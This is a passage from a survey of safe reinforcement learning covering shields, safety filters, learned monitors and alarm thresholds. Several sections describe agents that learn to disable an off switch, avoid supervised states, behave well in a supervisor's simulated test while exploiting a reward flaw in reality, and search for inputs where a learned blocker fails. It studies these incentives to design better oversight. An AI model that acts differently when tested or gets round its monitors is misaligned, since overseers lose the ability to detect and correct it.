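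Complicated rules also enlarge the game. When Bloem and colleagues combined rules for the data bus, computing a shield for three rules with 12 automaton states in total took a tenth of a second, but the computation for four rules with 23 states was still unfinished after an hour. Their method was especially sensitive to complicated rules because it also tracks every state a faulty design might be in. They expected this to matter little in practice, since most systems have only a few critical rules and these are often simple.

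*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) reduces the computation needed for rules that limit rates of change, such as a maximum acceleration. Checking acceleration requires three successive positions, and 100 possible positions give a million such triples. The paper's method computes the same shield while remembering only two positions, which leaves 10,000 pairs.

Continuous systems have infinitely many states, so a designer using this approach must first divide the states into cells. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) describes a tool that does this automatically for a very general class of systems. No algorithm can always determine exactly which cells a system in that class could reach next, so the tool tests a finite number of points in each cell and computes an approximate shield. This shield lacks the strict guarantee of the water tank's because the tool could miss a dangerous point between the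 ones it tests.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe obstacles to wider use other than size. They write that researchers have studied the theory of shields well but seldom apply shields in reinforcement learning, because convenient software is lacking and writing a model takes expertise. Their Python library computes a shield and connects it to standard training programs. The user supplies the model, the safety rule and a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. The library also generates the model for a collection of grid worlds, some with hostile opponents. For other tasks, users must build the model by hand and decide what it can leave out.

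## What a learner makes of being overridden (from 2016)

A shield's safety proof holds for every policy, including one that is still changing, but it doesn't show what the learner's policy will become. When a shield replaces an action, the learner experiences the consequences of an action it did not choose. Depending on the algorithm, the learner may come to act as if the shield did not exist, or it may learn to avoid situations where the shield intervenes.

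In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong studied how a learner's behavior changes when a human supervisor can interrupt it with a stop button. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so a trip outside earns only 0.5 on average. A robot that learns from these averages will stay indoors, although the designer set the rewards so that it would go out. Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, in the long run, it acts as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

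### Two learning rules

They showed that Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, has this property and that Sarsa, a close relative, does not. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward expected after action a in state s. After each step, both move the estimate for the executed action a fraction of the way towards a new value. For Q-learning this value is

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

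where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and the maximum covers all actions a′ there. For Sarsa it is

r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next. If a supervisor interrupts at that point, a′ is the action the supervisor forces.

The proof uses an example with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In state 1, action b earns 0.9 and keeps the agent there. Action a earns 1 and takes the agent to state 2, where it can earn 1 again unless an interruption forces it to take an action that earns nothing. Without interruptions, earning 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and always choosing b is worth 1.8. If the supervisor interrupts at least half of the visits to state 2, choosing a is worth at most 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to choose b and stay out of state 2. Q-learning still learns to choose a. The interruption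 lowers only its estimate for the forced action, which doesn't affect the maximum because a better action exists.

Safe-Sarsa repairs Sarsa with a small change to the update, which draws a′ from the agent's own policy instead of using the action the supervisor forced. The estimates then converge to the same values as in Q-learning.

Both results require the supervisor to let some actions through while the agent is learning, since otherwise the agent could never learn what state 2 offers. One schedule in the proof caps the probability of an interruption at 1 − c/√n on the nth visit to a state. With c = 1, the cap is 90% on the hundredth visit and 99% on the ten-thousandth. A strict shield does not meet this condition because it never lets an unsafe action through. A learner that updates only its estimate for the executed action therefore keeps its initial estimate for the unsafe one.

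Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. They left open whether it extends to algorithms that search directly for a good policy.

### Actions modified by any rule

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the analysis to almost any kind of override. Its modified-action MDP adds to the ordinary MDP a function P(a | π, s), which gives the probability of executing action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. For a pre-shield, this function gives the policy's probabilities after masking. The function can depend on the whole policy, so the model also covers a supervisor who tests the agent in one situation before letting it act in another.

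An agent could gain reward by working around such a supervisor in two ways. It could move to states where the supervisor interferes less, for example by disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt call this an adversarial state incentive. It could also shape its policy so that the supervisor does not react, which they call an adversarial policy incentive. The equation that a learner's algorithm solves determines which of these incentives the learner has.

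Q-learning solves

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where R is the reward function and E is the average over possible next states. The function P appears nowhere in this equation, so the solution is the policy that would be best if nobody modified the agent's actions. Q-learning has neither incentive. Langlois and Everitt prove that it converges to this solution provided the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often.

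Sarsa has two natural versions when actions can be overridden. Virtual Sarsa, which works like Safe-Sarsa, draws the next action from the agent's policy and has the same solution as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that is actually executed. Its estimates include the effect of future overrides, but it chooses its current action as if that action could not be overridden, so it has the state incentive but not the policy incentive.

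Empirical Sarsa may also never settle on a policy. In one example, a supervisor replaces action 3 with the harmful action 2 only if the policy chooses action 3 with certainty. As long as the policy sometimes does something else, action 3 has the highest estimate, so the algorithm moves towards choosing it every time. Once it does, the estimate for action 3 falls to −0.8, below action 1's estimate of 2, and the algorithm moves away from it again.

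Evolution strategies do not estimate the value of single actions. They try many variants of a policy and keep those with the highest total reward. Because the search measures reward with the supervisor in place, it has both incentives. If the supervisor fails to catch an odd-looking policy that gets more reward, the search will favour that policy. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to exploit errors in a learned action blocker.

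### A supervisor that tests in simulation

To compare the algorithms, Langlois and Everitt built a small environment called Simulation-Oversight. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. It can then complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Completing the task earns a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, with a penalty of 3.

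Each algorithm trained for ten million steps and reached the same policy in all 100 runs. The last column gives the average reward per episode implied by the environment's rules.

| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
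| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |
| Intended behaviour | Reality | Complete | Complete | 1.8 |

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa kept trying to exploit the flaw and losing 3 points for it. Empirical Sarsa moved to the simulation, where nobody intervenes. Evolution strategies found a policy that completes the task properly in the supervisor's test and exploits the flaw in reality. This policy earns the most and is the most dangerous of the four, because the test no longer gives any warning. Langlois and Everitt consider the low-scoring Q-learning agent arguably preferable, since its behaviour makes the flaw in the reward function obvious to the supervisor.

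The supervisor occasionally let the agent exploit the flaw during training, which helps explain the result for Q-learning. The agent explored by picking one of its three actions at random 10% of the time, so even a policy that prefers to exploit passed the test on about one visit in fifteen. On those visits, the agent could actually exploit the flaw and collect the 3 points. If the supervisor had caught every attempt, Q-learning would never have experienced that reward.

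### The off switch and the whisky

An agent that ignores overrides is easier to stop, but it also ignores damage to itself. Langlois and Everitt tested this in two grid worlds adapted from earlier work by Jan Leike and colleagues. In the first, a supervisor may permanently stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first detours to press a button that disables the off switch. In the second, a bottle of whisky lies on the direct route. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards the environment replaces 90% of the agent's actions with random ones that tend to lead away from the goal.

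Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. No algorithm got both right, because something changes the agent's actions in both worlds, and each algorithm either takes such changes into account or does not.

A designer can get both right by choosing how to record the changes. If the learner records the executed action, Q-learning ignores the override, as it should with an off switch. If the learner records the action it proposed, it treats the override as part of the environment's response. Q-learning then learns that after whisky, proposing to go right rarely takes the agent right, and it avoids the bottle. The second method works only if the override depends solely on the policy's action probabilities in the current state. It could not represent the supervisor in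 Simulation-Oversight, whose decision in reality depends on what the policy does in simulation.

### Which action gets the credit

The designer of a post-shield must choose how the learner treats each action the shield replaces. Suppose a car's policy proposes accelerating towards an obstacle and the shield brakes instead. Braking earns no immediate reward but leads to a total reward of 5 later (ignoring discounting), so the estimate for braking becomes 5. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two ways to treat the estimate for accelerating.

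The first is to penalize the proposed action. With a penalty of 2, the estimate for accelerating becomes −2 + 5 = 3, which is less than the 5 for braking, so the agent learns to propose braking without having to crash. The second is to give the proposed action the reward of the executed one. Both estimates are then 5, and the agent has no reason to prefer proposing the safe action. This does no harm while the shield is active, because both proposals end in braking. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay after training in either case, because even the penalty does not guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions.

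A third option is to learn only from the executed action and leave the estimate for accelerating unchanged. If that estimate started at 0, the agent will propose braking, but if it started at 10, the agent will propose accelerating forever, since no experience can correct the estimate. The result is less predictable with a neural network, because it has no separate entry for each action and training on other states can raise or lower the estimate.

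Zoon (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles*, tried two ways of teaching a driving agent not to propose actions that its shield would overrule. One adds fabricated experiences of the rejected actions to the training data, and the other changes the network's loss function. Both worked in a driving simulator, but they were tested only on a straight road, with and without other vehicles.

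A pre-shield avoids the credit problem because the proposed and executed actions are always the same. In effect, the agent learns in an MDP from which the shield has removed the unsafe actions. But it learns nothing about those actions, so its preferences among them are arbitrary if someone later removes the shield.

### Many proposals, one executed action

With continuous actions, a filter that moves each unsafe action to the nearest safe one creates another difficulty. When the robot is 1 metre from a wall, its barrier condition limits it to 1 m/s. Whether the policy proposes 1.5, 3 or 10 m/s, the robot moves at 1 m/s and earns the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. The learner normally improves its policy by working out which small change to an action would raise the reward. Here no small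 change affects the reward, so training doesn't move a policy that proposes 10 m/s back towards 1 m/s.

How much this matters depends on where the designer places the filter. If the designer treats the filter as part of the environment, a second network called the critic estimates the value of each proposed action, and it has to learn from experience that all speeds above 1 m/s are equivalent. If the designer treats the filter as the last layer of the policy, the learner calculates directly how the executed action changes with the proposed one. Above 1 m/s the executed action doesn't change, so the learner gets no learning signal in that direction.

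Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable values are the same in both arrangements. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy, but suitable corrections could make that arrangement match or outperform the other.

The usual fix is a penalty proportional to the distance between the proposed and executed actions. With a penalty of 0.1 for each m/s of correction, a proposal of 10 m/s loses 0.9 points, one of 3 m/s loses 0.2 and one of 1 m/s loses nothing, so the learner can again tell which way to improve. With a constant penalty, it would learn only that 10 and 3 are both wrong. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with proportional penalties often did better than agents with constant penalties or none. Later experiments with real quadrotors confirmed this result.

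### Does learning still converge?

Alshiekh and colleagues treat the shield and the environment together as one MDP. Each state combines the environment's state with the shield's, such as how long the water tank's valve has been open. The actions are the agent's proposals, and the transition probabilities account for any changes the shield makes to them. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs therefore converges on this one too.

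In the combined MDP, the learner finds the policy that is best with the shield in place. This is consistent with Langlois and Everitt's result that Q-learning finds the policy that is best without the shield, because the learner in their analysis records the executed actions rather than the ones it proposed, as it does in the combined MDP.

The argument has two conditions. First, the learner must have access to the shield's state as well as the environment's, unless the rule concerns only the environment's present state and the shield needs no memory. Second, the way the shield chooses corrections must not change over time. If it picks a substitute at random, the probabilities may depend on the current state and the learner's proposals but must otherwise stay fixed, because if they change, the shield and environment together are not an MDP.

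Converging to the best policy a shield allows is of little use if the shield blocks good actions. Hsu and colleagues' perfect filter avoids this problem, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained behind such a filter converges to the best safe policy. *FAITH* (2026), which trains a filter alongside the policy, has a similar result for perfect filters but notes that this result guarantees nothing about the deployed controller, whose filter is only an approximation.

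In practice, shields change when a designer corrects the model, relaxes an overcautious limit or lets the shield itself learn. Suppose the robot near the wall has learned to propose 3 m/s because the filter always reduced this to 1 m/s and the result was good. The designer then raises α from 1 to 3, which triples the permitted speed at that distance, so the same proposal now moves the robot at 3 m/s. If the new filter is valid, the robot still will not hit the wall, but its estimate for "propose 3 m/s" is still based on moving at 1 m/s.

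Many algorithms also store past experience and train on it repeatedly. When the filter changes, records that pair the proposed action with the outcome become inaccurate, but those that pair the executed action with the outcome stay accurate, since moving at 1 m/s has the same effect under any filter. This is a reason to store both actions. *FAITH* reduces the problem by updating its task policy only from new runs, which reflect the current filter, while its safety components learn from stored data.

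The filter can change most between training and deployment. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains competing robots behind learned filters, calls it critical to use the same filter in both phases. During training, the policy learns from the filter's interventions and develops tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. A different filter at deployment could make those tactics useless.

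### Taking the shield away

Engineers may want a policy that is safe without its shield, because the shield may be overcautious, too slow for the robot's computer or dependent on information available only in a simulator. Removing the shield also lets them analyse the policy as a single component. Whether the policy is safe alone depends on how much it relied on the shield during training.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) tested this in six grid worlds, including a maze with traps and a rover that must not run out of fuel. They used a pre-shield and the REINFORCE learning algorithm, and trained each agent for 5,000 episodes. Some agents kept the shield throughout. Others lost it after 1,000 episodes, either suddenly or gradually, as the probability of applying the shield at each step fell from one to zero. An episode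 can contain at most one violation, and the numbers are averages over the six tasks.

| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |

The agents that lost the shield suddenly had depended on it. All their training violations fall within the 4,000 episodes after the switch, a rate of 47%, compared with 63% for agents that never had a shield. Carr and colleagues explain that such an agent remembers some good decisions but still has to learn to avoid unsafe actions. When the shield fades out gradually instead, the agent occasionally takes an unsafe action and receives the negative reward, while the shield still blocks most of the others.

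Carr and colleagues say that agents that start with a shield remain safe without it. For the gradual method this is nearly true in their simulations, but it is not guaranteed, and the agents had to violate the rules 27 times first. That may be acceptable if the shield was overcautious and a violation is merely unfortunate, but it would be expensive with real drones.

The shield also improved performance after it was removed. In the maze, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield, but reached the goal after about 47 steps with it. Shielded agents therefore received the goal reward early in training, and they retained much of what they learned from it.

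In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) teach the policy about the filter while it is still active, so no violations are needed. They argue that a policy trained only behind a filter may never learn the constraint. During training, which happens only in simulation, their method filters actions and adds a reward term that favours proposals already satisfying the barrier condition. A Unitree G1 humanoid robot then avoided obstacles and climbed real stairs without a filter, under commands that would have made ordinary policies fail.

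Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) give the clearest measurement of dependence on a shield in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*. They simulated three disc-shaped robots that had to cross an arena with four obstacles. A barrier filter prevented all collisions during training. They then removed the filter and counted the episodes with at least one collision. They also tested the same policies, without retraining, on 16 robots and two obstacles.

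| Training method | Collisions, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Standard actor-critic learning from proposals | 98.3% | 100% |
| Learning only from executed actions | 8.0% | 100% |
| Imitating the filter only | 0% | 2% |
| Executed actions, plus imitating the filter | 0% | 7% |

In the three-robot test, the standard policy reached every goal but collided in almost every episode because it had relied on the filter to avoid collisions. According to Gadipudi and colleagues, the filter hides the consequences of unsafe proposals, so the critic values them by the good results of the filter's corrections. Learning only from executed actions removes this error, which explains the fall from 98.3% to 8.0%.

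The other reason is that a filter that prevents collisions also keeps near-collisions out of the training data. When the policy later runs without the filter, a small mistake can lead it into a state it never trained on. Such states are common with 16 robots, and learning from executed actions was no longer enough. Phan and colleagues' pendulum policies, which could learn only from the backup's substitute actions, failed in a similar way.

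To fill the gap, Gadipudi and colleagues generate artificial states in which robots are close to an obstacle, a wall or each other and moving towards it. They calculate what the filter would do in each state and train the policy to imitate it. No robot has to enter these states, so training stays collision-free. In tests with 16 robots, imitation alone gave the fewest collisions, but only 92.6% of robots reached their goals, compared with 99.6% when the policy also learned from rewards.

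Gadipudi and colleagues also prove how much safety imitation can provide for robots that control their speed directly. If the policy never breaks the barrier condition by more than ν, the barrier value h never falls below −ν/α. For the robot near the wall, suppose α is 1 per second and the policy exceeds the permitted speed by at most 0.05 m/s. The robot can then go at most 5 centimetres past the line where h = 0, however long it runs, so drawing that line 10 centimetres before the wall prevents a collision. But ν is hard to know for every state the robot will meet. The training error is only an average over the training states. From it, they derive a bound on the probability of a collision, which holds if the training states represent those met in deployment. For robots that control their acceleration, as in the table, they rely on tests instead.

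Gadipudi and colleagues' comparison with CBF-RL suggests that a reward term is less reliable in crowded spaces. With one robot, the CBF-RL policies collided in at most 4% of episodes. With three robots and four obstacles, under the conditions in the table, they collided in 44% of episodes and reached only 11% of their goals. The added reward discourages robots from going near anything, which they can't avoid when crossing a crowded space. But the researchers had to adapt CBF-RL to several robots and a different learning algorithm, so the result may not reflect how well the original method could do.

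The main practical gain from removing the filter is speed. For 20 robots, the joint filter took 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the time available, and needed the position and proposed action of every robot. The learned policy took 0.6 milliseconds per robot and used only what each robot could sense nearby. Such policies had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes with one or three robots, though by the usual statistical rule the true rate could still be as high as about one collision in 600 episodes. The researchers also flew up to five small quadrotors without a filter, and in 17 of 18 flights every drone reached its goal without contact.

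## Monitors learned from examples of danger (from 2017)

Most of the shields described so far need a written rule that defines failure and a model that predicts it, but for many dangers nobody can write either. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If it tips the carton over, someone has to wipe up the milk and replace the carton before the robot can go on learning. A designer would struggle to describe in camera pixels which gripper movements will topple a carton, but can easily show a computer examples. A monitor trained on such examples can cover dangers that nobody can specify, but it comes without a proof, and it both misses some dangers and raises false alarms.

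### Imitating a human supervisor

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) trains a monitor to imitate a person. The person watches a new agent play a slowed-down video game and checks each proposed action before it takes effect. If the action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one and the agent receives a penalty. The computer records every state and action and whether the person blocked it. A neural network called the Blocker learns from these records to make the same decisions, then permanently replaces the person.

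The researchers chose events in three Atari games to treat as catastrophes, since the games contain no real ones. They supervised agents in these games for about 4.5 hours, and the Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
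| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The supervisor could prevent all three kinds at the last moment, so they needed no skill at the game. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier.

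The Blocker gives each action a score and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. Since a missed catastrophe was worse than an unnecessary block, the researchers chose the threshold to avoid misses. Their method starts with a very low threshold, which blocks many safe actions, and raises it until the agent can learn the game.

They also trained agents that received the penalty but were no longer blocked after the human phase ended. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a game, so it could never gain by causing a catastrophe. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but they never stopped causing them, and they scored worse than the blocked agents.

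In Pong, the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it has learned while it trains on other things. Saunders and colleagues tested this by counting the catastrophes that the blocked agent still attempted after mastering the game, which averaged 0.012 per game. Always choosing the most probable action, instead of drawing one at random, did not help (0.079 per game). Switching off learning reduced the rate to 0.003, and doing both reduced it to zero. While the agent was learning, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. An agent that has behaved well for a long time may therefore still need its shield.

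The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when used with agents it had not been trained on. These agents had different designs, and one had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

Road Runner was harder because the agent can score more by dying. If it dies at the right moment, it replays part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker did not detect the danger, presumably because the position looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut deaths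 from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. They describe the agent's exploration as a random search for inputs on which the Blocker fails.

### What the labels cost

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs for each observation, N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations the person has to watch for each catastrophe. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 catastrophes and 166 observations, which comes to about 4.4 hours.

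The estimate is low because a new agent attempts catastrophes all the time. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid them, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that already avoided catastrophes this well, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. In another Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges it can fall from, which would take a person at least a year to watch.

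A better learner can take more of a supervisor's time, because it soon stops producing examples of danger for the monitor to learn from. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with agents that explore aggressively and run into many catastrophes early. Another suggestion is to call the supervisor only when the agent approaches something unfamiliar. This saves time only if the program that decides when to call never misses a new danger.

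### Safety critics and recovery policies

The Blocker learned which actions a person would stop. A safety critic learns how likely an action is to end in failure later, even if nothing is wrong yet. It is a second network, trained alongside the policy, and its estimate obeys

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q(s′, a′)].

Here c is 1 if state s is already a failure and 0 otherwise. The other symbols mean the same as in the formulas for Q-learning and Sarsa, but Q adds up failures instead of rewards. If γ is 1, Q is the probability that the agent will ever fail. If γ is 0.9 and a glass is certain to fall in three steps, Q is 0.9³ = 0.73, and if it is certain to fall in twelve steps, Q is 0.28.

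Thananjeyan and colleagues' Recovery RL uses this estimate to switch between two policies. The task policy learns only to earn reward. When it proposes an action with Q above a threshold, a recovery policy, trained to make Q as small as possible, acts instead. With a threshold of 0.3, the recovery policy would take over when the glass is three steps from falling, but not when it is twelve steps away. This is a Simplex system, except that the decision module and the backup controller are both learned and unverified.

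Both need examples of failure before the robot starts. The researchers produced these on purpose, for example by steering the robot towards the nearest obstacle. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pull a red block out from among others without toppling any. About 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good results on this task, although the main experiments used 20,000. The method did much worse without any such preparation. Leaving out later updates to the critic and the recovery policy hurt performance less.

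When Recovery RL's recovery policy overrides the task policy, the task policy learns as if its own proposed action had been carried out. Without this relabelling, the task policy rarely completed the task. Gadipudi and colleagues' robots did better when they learned from the executed actions, but they had to operate without their filter afterwards, whereas Recovery RL keeps its recovery policy.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared the methods by the ratio of completed tasks to violations. In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method, mostly because it had fewer violations. It was three times as high on a surgical research robot that had to bring its instrument within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles, although each method had only three runs on that robot. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation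 happened, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy failed to avert it. The researchers suggest using the critic to call a human at such moments.

### Better critics and better recoveries

*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the critic with a world model, a network that predicts what will happen over the next few steps. The world model simulates the task policy's plan and adds up the predicted failures. In four simulated tasks, the robots had fewer failures with the world model than with Recovery RL's critic. The largest difference was in a game with a rolling ball, where failures over a million training steps fell from 1,687 to 879. In a task with a fragile vase, the results varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance.

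On a real robot arm, the full method reduced failures during training by 73% compared with the same learning algorithm without protection. A person had to spend 30 to 60 minutes per task guiding the arm through successes, failures and recoveries.

A critic can also be wrong without any sign of it in its output, because a network gives an estimate for every input, even one unlike anything it trained on. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) therefore uses a critic that outputs both the risk and a measure of how much evidence supports that estimate. The recovery policy takes over if the risk is high or there is little evidence. When the researchers trained the critic on more examples from one region, its uncertainty there fell, as it should. They compared the method with a critic that estimates only the risk, using the same recovery policy for both.

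| Task | Unsafe events in training: no recovery policy | Risk only | Risk or uncertainty | Unsafe runs the critic recognised: familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling a block from a stack (simulated) | 270 | 220 | 154 | 92% | 73% |
| Placing a nut on a peg (simulated) | 450 | 358 | 310 | 66% | 48% |
| Plugging in a USB connector (real) | 56 | 35 | 15 | 82% | 57% |

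The USB robot also finished its training with a higher success rate, 83% compared with 68%. But the critic is fragile. It missed 43% of the unsafe USB runs when the table held unfamiliar objects and the cables were laid out differently (last column). Shithil and Liu state that the method does not guarantee zero violations.

*SafeExplorer* (2026) instead trains the policy to stay where recovery succeeds. Its agents needed recovery 2.1 to 4.2 times less often than agents not trained this way. The benefit was clearest when a simulated four-legged robot had an unreliable recovery policy. The robot survived 91% of handovers with this training and 70% without it. With a reliable recovery policy, both kinds of agent survived almost every time. These figures come from one training run per setting.

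### Warning signs inside the agent

The monitor in *SMARLA*, by Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), works without observing the environment. It checks only the agent's own estimates of future reward, one for each action, for patterns that tend to come before a violation.

1. It divides each estimate by a fixed width, rounds up, and treats states with the same results as one. With a width of 5, a state with estimates 12 and 8 becomes (3, 2), and so does a state with 14 and 6. On a simulated motorway, this reduced 115,730 recorded states to 136 groups.
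2. It keeps a list of the groups the agent has visited in the current episode.
3. A random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees, estimates from the list how likely the episode is to end in a violation. The spread among the trees gives a margin of error.
4. The monitor raises an alarm when the upper end of that margin reaches 50%.

The researchers tested it on 1,000 new episodes of each of three tasks, with agents that had finished training.

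| Task | Violations predicted | Average step of the alarm | Average steps left | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a cart with a pole on its track | 99 of 99 | 41 | 104 | 11 (1%) |
| Driving a weak car up a hill without crossing the left border | 132 of 132 | 21 | 74 | 2 (0.2%) |
| Motorway driving without collisions | 40 of 59 | 4 | 3 | 46 (4.8%) |

Raising the alarm only once the lower end of the margin reached 50% removed all 11 false alarms in the cart task, but the average alarm then came at step 57. On the motorway, waiting only reduced false alarms from 46 to 38. The monitor had only a few steps of information there before each collision, and its warning sometimes left a single step to react.

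*SAFE* (2025) applies a similar idea to vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It found that the network's internal activity during failing runs tends to fall into the same region whatever the task. A small second network can learn to recognise that region from runs labelled only as successes or failures, and it adds less than a millisecond per step. In simulation, the second network gave a failed run a higher failure score than a successful one about 82% of the time on tasks it had trained on, and 78% on new tasks. The best alternative reached 74% on new tasks, and guessing would give 50%.

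### Thresholds from conformal prediction

Turning a score into an alarm requires a threshold. Many recent robot monitors set it using conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

Suppose an engineer records 99 successful runs, notes the highest score in each, and sets the threshold at the fifth-highest of these 99 scores. If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm during the run is 5%. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses this method with a target false-alarm rate of 10%.

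If the engineer has only ten runs and wants at most 10% false alarms, the threshold has to be the highest score, which a new run exceeds with probability 1/11, or 9%. No threshold taken from ten scores can guarantee a lower rate. A new run exceeds the second-highest score with probability 2/11, or 18%, even though nine tenths of the ten scores are no higher than it. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits this correction for small samples and accordingly treats its error rate as approximate.

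A single threshold may not suit a whole run, since a robot's score may normally be low at the start and high during a difficult grasp. The monitor can instead follow the average score of successful runs over time and add a margin wide enough to contain most of those runs from beginning to end. FIPER, the monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, includes this as an option. With it, FIPER caught 72% of failures, and 84% of successful runs finished without an alarm. The 91% of failures mentioned earlier came from another option, which sets a separate threshold for each moment, but only 65% of successful runs then finished without an alarm. The guarantee does not cover this second option, because a run has a new chance of a false alarm at every step.

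The guarantee also doesn't cover missed alarms. FIPER sets its thresholds from successful runs only, so it misses failures that produce ordinary scores, however carefully the engineer chooses the threshold. To bound missed alarms in the same way, the engineer would need failed runs.

A monitor can raise alarms early and still be inaccurate. In the chair-pushing task in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (FIPER), an earlier method raised its alarms at the start of failed runs, the best possible detection time, but its accuracy was 50%, the same as flagging every run. The paper therefore proposes a score that is higher when correct alarms come earlier and lower when there are false alarms.

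### When danger is rare

Even a monitor with low error rates can be wrong most of the time it intervenes. Suppose one action in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor blocks 99% of dangerous actions and 1% of safe ones. In a million actions, it blocks 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 safe ones, or about 100 safe actions for each dangerous one.

A robot that acts ten times a second would have a safe action blocked every ten seconds, and a dangerous one would get through about once every 28 hours. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.01% to reduce wrong blocks to one for each dangerous action. If a second monitor had the same error rates but made independent mistakes, blocking only the actions that both monitors flagged would achieve this and still catch 98% of dangerous actions. However, monitors trained on the same examples are likely to make many of the same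 mistakes.

The motorway results for SMARLA show the effect at a much higher rate of danger. SMARLA raised an alarm in only 4.8% of safe episodes, but because collisions were uncommon, 46 of its alarms were false and 40 were correct.

As the agent improves, the monitor wrongly blocks more safe actions for each dangerous one, even if its error rates stay the same. Saunders and colleagues' Pong agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 observations at first and once in 100,000 later. A monitor with the error rates in the example would wrongly block fewer than two safe actions per dangerous one at the start and about 1,000 at the end.

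Laboratory tests can hide this because they include many failures. The real-robot recordings for *SAFE* contain 30 successes and 30 failures for each task. With this mix, 99% of the example monitor's alarms would be correct.

### When the policy moves away from its monitor

A monitor learns from the behaviour of a particular policy. As that policy keeps learning, it reaches states and tries actions that the monitor's examples do not cover, a change statisticians call distribution shift.

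A safety critic can become outdated even in familiar states, because it estimates what will happen if the agent keeps behaving as it did during training. Suppose a delivery robot always slows down before a corner. The critic learns that driving at full speed ten metres before the corner is safe. If the robot later learns to take the corner without slowing down, the same speed at the same place can lead to a crash, but the critic still rates it as low risk.

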